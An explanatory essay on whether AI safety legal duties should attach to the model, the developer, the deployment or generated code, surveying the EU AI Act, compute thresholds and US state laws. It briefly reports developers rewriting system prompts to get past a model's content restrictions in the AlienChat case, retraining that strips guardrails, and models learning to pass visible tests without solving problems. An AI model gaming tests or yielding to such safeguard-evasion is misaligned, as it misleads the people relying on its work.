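# Should AI safety obligations attach to the model, the deployment or the artifacts it produces?

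## Models, systems, deployments and artifacts

AI safety obligations are legal duties to prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence, for example by testing, keeping documentation or reporting accidents. Legislators can attach these duties to the trained model, the company that trains it, the way someone uses an AI system, or the code and designs that the system produces.

The choice matters most for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. The same model may help to write a school newsletter and part of a medical device's software, and the people who trained it will probably know about neither. Several organisations are involved between the model's training and the device's use on a patient. There is a growing body of law, and a good deal of disagreement, about which of them should check what and when.

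### From training to finished product

A model begins as an architecture, which is a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the developer feeds text, code or other data through the structure, and an optimisation procedure gradually changes the parameters so that the outputs score better. The parameters usually stay fixed after training. The trained model can compute an output from an input, but it has no user interface and no access to anyone's files.

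An AI system consists of a model and the components that let the model take inputs and give outputs. These components typically include an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and tools such as web search. A coding agent, for example, is a system whose model works in a loop, reading files, writing code, running tests and reacting to the results until the task is finished.

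Deployment means putting a system to use in a particular setting for a particular purpose. A hospital that lets a chatbot answer questions about visiting hours has deployed it. If staff start asking the same chatbot about drug doses, that is a second deployment with quite different risks, even though the system has not changed.

An artifact is a lasting output of an AI system, such as code or a design, that people can use without the system. Many other outputs matter only when someone reads them. Engineers sometimes call the trained model an artifact too, but the two need separate names here. A manufacturer may build an artifact into a product and sell it to people who have never used the AI system.

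| Step | Who acts | What they can see | What they often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Model developer | Training data, test results, known failure modes | The settings in which the model will end up |
| Building the system | System builder | The prompts, filters and tools it adds | Weaknesses that the developer has not disclosed |
| Deploying the system | Organisation that uses it | The purpose, and who could get hurt | Limitations that others found earlier in the chain |
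| Putting an artifact into a product | Product manufacturer | The code or design, and how the product behaves in tests | Which model produced the artifact, and from what instructions |

The picture of the first three steps comes largely from Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study by legal scholars at Queen Mary University of London. Their own labels are developer, deployer and user, followed by the recipient, who feels the effects without having had any part in producing them. (Their "deployer" is the system builder. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses that word for the party that uses a system under its own authority, and calls the party that develops a model or system and supplies it under its own name the provider.)

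Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to pass down the supply chain. Companies keep some of it confidential. Sometimes the company that created the risk is unaware of it. And some risks come from the interaction of components from different suppliers, so they only appear once the system is in use. No party knows about all the risks, and Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on any one of them would make it liable for things it can neither know about nor control. They would still hold the organisation that carries on the regulated activity primarily responsible, and give the others duties in proportion to what each contributes, knows and could prevent.

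Real supply chains are more complicated than four rows can show. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 large model providers and used automated searches of public documents to map the organisations connected with them. It found about 9,700 actors, or 4,520 after dropping those that seldom appeared. One organisation often holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. The map probably undercounts the small firms that put models into specialised products, because public documents leave out private deals and the coverage is densest around the big providers.

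### Where the model ends and the system begins

If the law gives some duties to model suppliers and others to system suppliers, everyone in the supply chain needs to know which they supply. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, looked for an agreed distinction between the two and did not find one. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found definitions of "AI system" and related terms 83 times but definitions of "AI model" and related terms only 43 times, and many of the model definitions described a model only by its relation to a system.

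Most of the official definitions derive from documents of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries. In 2019 the OECD used "model" to mean a representation of the environment in which a system operates. By 2024 it also used the word for the component that turns inputs into outputs, and Sun and colleagues count five different senses in that year's explanatory memorandum. The OECD did not intend that text to settle liability, and problems began when binding law borrowed from it.

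Sun and colleagues propose narrow definitions for today's neural networks. A model consists of trained parameters and their architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Under these definitions, a component is classified by whether it is part of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. A low-rank adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to an existing model, is part of the model. A system prompt is not, and neither is a database that the system searches for facts. Filters can be inside or outside the model, because some are trained and others are hand-written rules. Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools belong to the system. The practical reason to include them is that whoever assembles the agent normally chooses them.

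When a firm trains a general-purpose model a little further and sells the result, its duties depend on whether the result counts as a new model. If it does, the firm owes a model provider's duties. If it doesn't, the original developer's tests may be the only ones anybody has to run, and those tests were run on a model that behaved differently. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a modification using a third of the original training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) may create a new model. Sun and colleagues point out that far lighter retraining can remove a model's safety guardrails. A firm could therefore change the behaviour that the tests covered and stay below the threshold, leaving nobody with a clear duty to test again. The opposite could also happen, with two companies each paying for the same check.

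The paper argues that companies can divide the work by contract wherever they like, as long as some identifiable party bears each duty. That condition seems right, but the argument of Reed and colleagues suggests that it isn't enough, because an identifiable party can still be unable to see the thing it is responsible for.

Sun and colleagues discuss a case in which a court dealt with this boundary in practice. The developers of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app, connected it to someone else's large language model. The Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) reports the first court's findings in *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The developers wrote and rewrote system prompts to get past the model's restrictions on sexual content. The app gained some 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of them paying. Police experts examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying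 users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene.

The defendants argued that the ability to produce such text was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court focused on what they had added, and in September 2025 it convicted them of producing obscene material for profit. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026), in the Beijing News, reports that on appeal the Shanghai court changed the offence on 3 December 2026 to producing and disseminating such material, but left the sentences at four years and eighteen months. Prosecutors had originally brought the case to trial as one of dissemination only. The authorities therefore agreed that the developers were to blame, but disagreed about whether they had made the text, passed it on, or both.

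A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, reasoned in much the same way about six people who had bypassed a model's safeguards to sell obscene pictures. According to *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), an article in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), the court held that the users who chose characters and typed the requests did so within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output.

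Control is a workable test when someone has deliberately broken a safeguard. It helps much less when the model developer, system builder and user have all behaved reasonably and the output is still wrong, which is the more common case with faulty code.

### Four questions about a duty

Any safety duty can be analyzed by asking what triggers it, who must comply, what is examined to check compliance, and when.

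- **The trigger** is the fact that brings the duty into force, such as the training compute, the company's revenue or the intended use.
- **The bearer** is the person or company that has to comply.
- **The object of assessment** is the thing under examination. It may be a model, a company's procedures, a system in its setting, or a piece of code.
- **The timing** may be before release, at intervals during use, or after an accident.

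In the AlienChat case, the obligation fell on the people who built the system, and a sample of its outputs was examined after the harm had occurred. A duty to test an app before launch could fall on the same people but require entirely different evidence.

The trigger for an obligation need not match its object. Legislators may choose a trigger because it is easy to measure, then require an examination of something else that they care about more. Triggers and objects can also vary within one law. The EU AI Act has one set of duties for providers of general-purpose models and another for providers of high-risk systems. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, so it may take on duties long after the system was first sold. The duties on model providers also extend beyond the model itself. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing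 systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, and the accompanying code of practice lists output filters and staged access among the suitable measures. Both are system-level measures under Sun and colleagues' definitions.

An obligation that applies to a service can leave a problem in the underlying model unresolved. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training. The order applied to the service, although part of the complaint concerned data already used to train the model. OpenAI restored the service after adding transparency measures and new rights for users, but it did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the data used in earlier training.

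### Why artifacts are a separate problem

When a developer withdraws a model, the model stops producing new code, but the code it has already produced keeps working because that code runs on an ordinary processor without the model.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured how long code lasts by following 648,959 lines that people and coding agents had added to 215 open-source projects. It tested the idea that agents write disposable code, which projects accept quickly and soon rewrite. The study tracked each line until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, at least five months after the project accepted it. Most lines of every kind remained unchanged. With each accepted contribution given equal weight, 24% of lines from agents that work under a developer's supervision, such as GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, had been changed or deleted, compared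 with 38% for Devin, a more autonomous agent, and 34% for human code.

It is less certain whether agent code outlasts human code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, started from a larger set of 854,139 lines from the same projects and ran 88 versions of the analysis. For the supervised agents, the estimates nearly always pointed towards longer survival. For Devin, 15 of 22 versions showed earlier modification when every line was treated as independent, but only 3 did after the analysis allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together. For safety law, the comparison matters less than the fact that agent code persists, which is true whichever lasts longer. These were open-source projects in 2025, and nobody selected them for being safety-critical (able to kill or injure people, or do serious physical damage, if they fail).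 A line may also have survived because it is correct or because nobody has looked at it since.

Artifacts also change hands. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the later changes to agent code, whichever way the changes were counted. Human and agent work can be mixed even before these changes. In the first study, they checked 325 accepted contributions credited to agents and found that a human and an agent had both made substantial changes in 71 of them. Programmers also copy whole libraries from one project into another, often without any record of which system wrote them.

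Copied code can end up in settings its maker never considered. A routine that smooths temperature readings may suit a greenhouse, where a brief spike doesn't matter, but in an incubator for premature babies it could delay an alarm. The routine hasn't changed and has no bug in the ordinary sense, so a test of the model, the coding agent or even the routine in its original setting could miss the danger.

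All this is true of human-written code too, but one can often ask a human programmer what a function was meant to assume. Asking the AI system is a poor substitute because, as Reed and colleagues note, a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true. The model's developer may have tested the model at great length but has probably never seen the function.

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate, which its software calculates from the prescription. Suppose that one company trains a general-purpose model, a second builds a coding agent around it, and an engineer at a pump manufacturer asks the agent for a dose-calculation function. The function takes the dose in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, the patient's weight in kilograms and the drug's concentration in milligrams per millilitre. It returns the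 rate in millilitres per hour: dose × weight × 60 ÷ (concentration × 1,000). For a dose of 5, a weight of 70 kilograms and a concentration of 1.6, it returns about 13.1. If another part of the software passes the weight in pounds, the function receives 154 instead of 70 and returns 28.9, more than twice the intended rate. The engineer reads the code, renames two variables, runs some tests and adds the function to the pump's software. Two years later, the manufacturer copies it into a second pump with a different touchscreen. By then, the first company has withdrawn the model, the record of the agent's session is gone, and the nurse who enters a patient's weight doesn't know that an AI system was involved.

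## Duties triggered by the model

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. Anyone who supplies one in the EU has certain duties regardless of how customers use it. The rules therefore cover the model behind the pump engineer's coding agent, even though the model's developer does not know about the pump.

### How the EU classifies a model

A provider first has to work out whether its model is general-purpose. Under the Act, a general-purpose model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but borderline cases are hard to settle on that wording. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, asks whether it covers GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act include a rule of thumb. According to the *General FAQ* on these guidelines, a model normally counts if its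 training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. A very large model may fall outside the category if it does one narrow job, and a smaller one may qualify if it can do a wide range of tasks.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give separate documentation to companies that build AI systems on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from both documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

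"Systemic risk" is a legal term for a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the supply chain at scale. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model can be classed as having systemic risk in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission takes to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, and its criteria include the number of users and access to tools.

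Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. If the Commission has itself designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons.

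### A worked calculation

The usual approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Computing the model's output takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Caputo puts the training data of leading models in early 2025 at around 15 trillion tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on that much text, the sum is:

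6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 63% of the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply. A model trained on the same data would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Position under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²² | Just below the rule of thumb for general-purpose models |
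| Medium model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk |
| Large model | 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, with a presumption of systemic risk |
| Further training of the medium model | 70 billion | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | Far too little to presume a new model |

In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) also allows developers to estimate compute from the hardware. In practice, this means multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of that speed actually used. The two methods should roughly agree if the developer's records are good.

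The last row of the table covers companies that adapt someone else's model. The guidelines generally presume a new model when the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. To pass that threshold with the medium model, a company would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A company that trains it on 100 million tokens of its own code uses less than 0.001% of the original compute.

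Lawyers and officials describe this rule slightly differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, treats the one-third figure as a presumption within a wider test, which asks case by case whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ presents the figure as closer to a fixed threshold. Light retraining that strips out a model's safeguards could make a company a provider under the first reading but not the second. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. According to the FAQ, a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data.

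### What the largest models' providers owe

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation.** They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour.
- **Mitigation.** They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, its release or its use.
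- **Reporting.** They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- **Security.** They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Someone who steals the parameters can run the model without the filters and monitoring that surrounded it.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice turns them into specific measures that providers can follow to show compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Meta refused, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider that doesn't sign still has the same duties and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

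The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only start to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office intends to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use these powers if the dialogues are not enough. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments in 2026 delayed other parts of the Act, but the National Law Review notes that it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

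### Why start with the model?

A flaw in a widely used model can reach thousands of products, and each product's maker may notice only a small part of the problem or none of it. The model's developer can fix the flaw once, and every product that calls the current version gets the fix. Testing by the developer also saves each product maker from paying for the same test.

Customers are also badly placed to find or fix habits that a model acquired in training. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. A company that builds a coding agent on the model can tell it not to do this and add its own checks, but it usually can't inspect the training data or the scoring that produced the habit. A copy of the parameters would help only a little, because nobody can read them as a programmer reads source code. The habit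 may also appear too rarely for one customer's tests to find. The developer can test on a much larger scale and, if necessary, retrain the model.

Some harm can occur before there is a product to inspect. A thief may copy the parameters, or the developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. Rules that apply only once a customer starts using a system come too late to prevent either.

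An administrative argument also supports these duties. Caputo observes that rules aimed at the largest training runs place the burden on a few wealthy companies and spare ordinary users. Together, these arguments make a good case for examining models when the hazard carries over from one product to another, as skill at hacking does. The case is weaker for hazards that depend on the setting, and it doesn't show that training compute is the right way to choose which models to examine.

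### Is training compute the right trigger?

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the basic weakness of a definition based on compute. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The definition can therefore stop matching the models it was meant to cover, particularly as better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute.

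Caputo made a more specific objection in January 2025. Most of the thinking behind compute thresholds assumed that models improve mainly through more pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He thought pretraining might be reaching its limits while companies found other ways to improve their models. The objection holds even if pretraining never reached its limits, since it depends only on the other ways working.

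One of them is to use more inference compute, the computation a model performs when answering. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from the medium model in the table takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the same model first writes 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much computation, and its answer to a hard problem may be much better, even though its training compute hasn't changed. A regulator who tests the model with little inference compute could therefore underestimate what it can do for a customer who uses much more.

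Small reasoning models make the mismatch easier to see. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper companion to its o1-preview model. OpenAI reported that o1-mini scored 70% on an American mathematics competition exam, against about 45% for o1-preview, though it was weaker on general knowledge. Ranking models by size can therefore put them in the wrong order for a particular skill, which matters if a regulator is worried about that skill. OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of either model, so the example can't show that a dangerous model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

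Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, is a less clear-cut case. Caputo suggests that the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be stretched quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable. That seems too pessimistic for reinforcement learning before release, because the Act's recital 111 counts all computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. This computation is harder to count than pretraining, however, because the model may generate many attempts for each one that changes its parameters, and the simple formula leaves out the computation used to generate them. An operation used for reinforcement learning may also add more capability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly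 in capability.

Multi-agent systems fit the trigger worst. Several copies of a model can divide up a job, with one planning, others writing code and another checking it, and together they may do what a single copy could not. No parameter has changed, so the training compute is the same. Caputo thinks the Act's choice of "model" over "system" was reasonable when legislators drafted it but has since become a liability. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) concedes that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after learning that someone has assembled the dangerous combination.

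The threshold also covers more models than its drafters intended. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The threshold dates from 2023, and many of these models will be well behind the best.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. They want a first filter that is easy to apply, and compute works well as one. A developer can estimate it before training and so know early whether the rules will apply. Compute is also hard to manipulate, and a regulator can verify it without settling what counts as a dangerous capability. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the provider can contest the result. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the duties then apply only if the Commission uses its power to designate the model.

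Another reply is to keep the threshold up to date, as Article 51 requires the Commission to do when necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also support a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* that, according to an internal note, the Commission had prioritised reviewing the compute threshold that year and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. The official text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. Raising it would release the second-rank models, but to catch a small model with unusual abilities, the Commission would still need the criteria it has put off.

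Legislators can also write capability into the trigger itself. A May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, along with any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped the second part and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which made the definition narrower. A capability trigger would deal properly with o1-mini. Its drawback is that a developer may have to test a model to learn whether it has a duty to test it, and the result depends on who chooses the tests. (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would avoid the measurement by attaching duties to the company that develops the models, an idea that some state laws partly share.)

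A compute threshold seems defensible as one of several tests, any of which can bring a model under regulation, provided that someone also looks for capable models below the threshold. It is much less convincing as the only test.

### Release controls in the United States

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order used compute as the trigger, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his own order of 2 June 2026 relies on capability. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Developers of these models could then let the government examine them for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes in *License to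 Model* (2026) that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to them. Anthropic took the models offline. In late June the department allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department then lifted the controls on both models, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and they returned on 1 July.

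An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter named the two models and didn't mention any particular output. That made it an unusually pure case of regulating the model, but it had no general trigger, so another developer could not have told from the letter whether its own model was next. Forecast International judged that the classified benchmark was almost certainly unfinished, and Lawfare cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

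Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, calls the letter the pre-clearance regime that the order had disclaimed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary. This is formally correct, but a developer that has seen a competitor's best models become unavailable for more than two weeks has a strong reason to take part.

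It is hard to say more because the framework is secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but didn't publish it. Conner lists basic open questions, such as which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

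The government has since added a nonbinding accord with the leading developers. On 3 December 2026, the two sides set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and that control standards and board reviews have January deadlines.

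Three proposals in Congress would write controls into law, but none has been enacted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | Main control |
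|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards and tests before internal or external deployment |

Hashim and colleagues consider MONITOR a formal version of what the administration already does, and they consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let a federal testing body limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a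 long time at AI's current pace of development.

### What a model evaluation can say about the pump

The evaluations that Article 55 requires are meant to find systemic risks. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. An evaluator could do these evaluations well without ever asking the model to calculate a dose.

A broader evaluation could be more useful to the pump manufacturer. Suppose a tester gives the model 1,000 programming tasks involving doses and units, and it gets 990 right. If the engineer's request resembles those tasks, the unchecked function has about a 1% chance of being wrong. Among 10,000 such functions in different products, about 100 would probably be faulty. The tester might also find that the model rarely adds a check for implausible weights, and reviewers could then look for that omission.

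The score doesn't show which functions are faulty. The engineer would learn more about this function by running it on a single prescription with a known answer than by giving the model another thousand tasks. Neither test would show that another part of the pump's software supplies the weight in pounds.

The compute trigger is no better a guide to this danger, because the function is a single line of arithmetic that a model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP could write, correctly or incorrectly. Even if the Commission recalled the model, both pumps would keep using the function. The model's provider must give documentation of the model's limitations to companies that build it into AI systems. That includes the maker of the coding agent but not the pump manufacturer, which has taken only the code.

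## Duties triggered by the developer

A law can also attach duties to the company that trains the models. This approach, called entity-based regulation, is common in American banking and insurance, where a firm's size can determine its duties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes it for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Under the proposal, some rules about models and uses would remain but be secondary.

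Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work towards models with a broad range of abilities counts, so a company could spend $2 billion on software that reads X-rays and remain outside the rule. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another or count only spending on compute. (Ball now works for OpenAI, which the rule would cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on which he advised.)

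### Why regulate the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A drug takes years to develop, and once a batch has shipped, little the manufacturer does can make it more dangerous. American law therefore applies its requirements drug by drug. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because a widely used system constantly faces new attacks and its safety depends on how well the company monitors it.

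Some of the risks a developer creates would not show up in any test of a model. A foreign government could steal a training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee could sabotage the systems that the developer relies on for safety, or managers could quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent this. A developer could also use a powerful model only internally, for example to trade on financial markets. The danger would then depend partly on the developer's staff, its trading strategies and the other software used with the model.

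Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that has no knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. An evaluator who tested each model separately could miss what the pair can do.

A company trigger also avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one, which the EU tries to settle with its one-third rule. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer might report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in all the models it is training, storing or deploying. It would make an extra disclosure before any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

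The paper also rejects dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, because a developer that takes on duties by finding such a capability has a reason not to look for one. A spending trigger removes this incentive, since the company has the same duties whatever its tests find. The paper leaves open how strict those duties should be, with options ranging from publishing basic safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo.

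### California's two triggers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies most of its requirements only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue condition (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The developer must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which the Act defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act calls a developer that meets both conditions a "large frontier developer".

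The table applies SB 53 and the $1 billion spending trigger to four invented companies.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | Spending on frontier research | Duties under SB 53 | Spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $5 billion | $4 billion | All | Covered |
| Start-up with rich investors | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million | $2 billion | Only those on every frontier developer | Covered |
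| Large firm that combines many smaller models | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | None | Covered |
| Efficient newcomer | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $100 million | $300 million | None | Not covered |

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a similar mixed approach, in which training one large model would bring all of a company's risky activities under regulation. They consider it a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some drawbacks of a compute trigger. The third company in the table illustrates one of these drawbacks.

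The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

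Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce these risks, and then follow it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the framework must cover models the company uses only internally. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

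Every frontier developer, including the start-up in the table, has other duties. It must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The Act therefore lets companies design most of their own safety practices and requires them to disclose those practices. *Trust but Verify* defends this as a way to gather evidence for later laws while the risks are still poorly understood. The approach depends on the state being able to check what companies disclose, and the report recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

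### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Descriptions of the earlier bill, such as the one in the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, no longer match the Act, because that bill also covered some smaller models if they had cost at least $5 million to build. The amended Act uses the same two thresholds as California's, 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

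Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires outside audits.

| Law | Signed | In force | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, later amended | January 2027 | Not required |
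| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with the framework duty from January 2028 | Every year, from January 2028 |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit Illinois requires as a check on whether the developer has complied with the Act, though some law firms call it an audit of AI models. A company could pass by following its published procedures, even if those procedures failed to find a serious flaw in a model.

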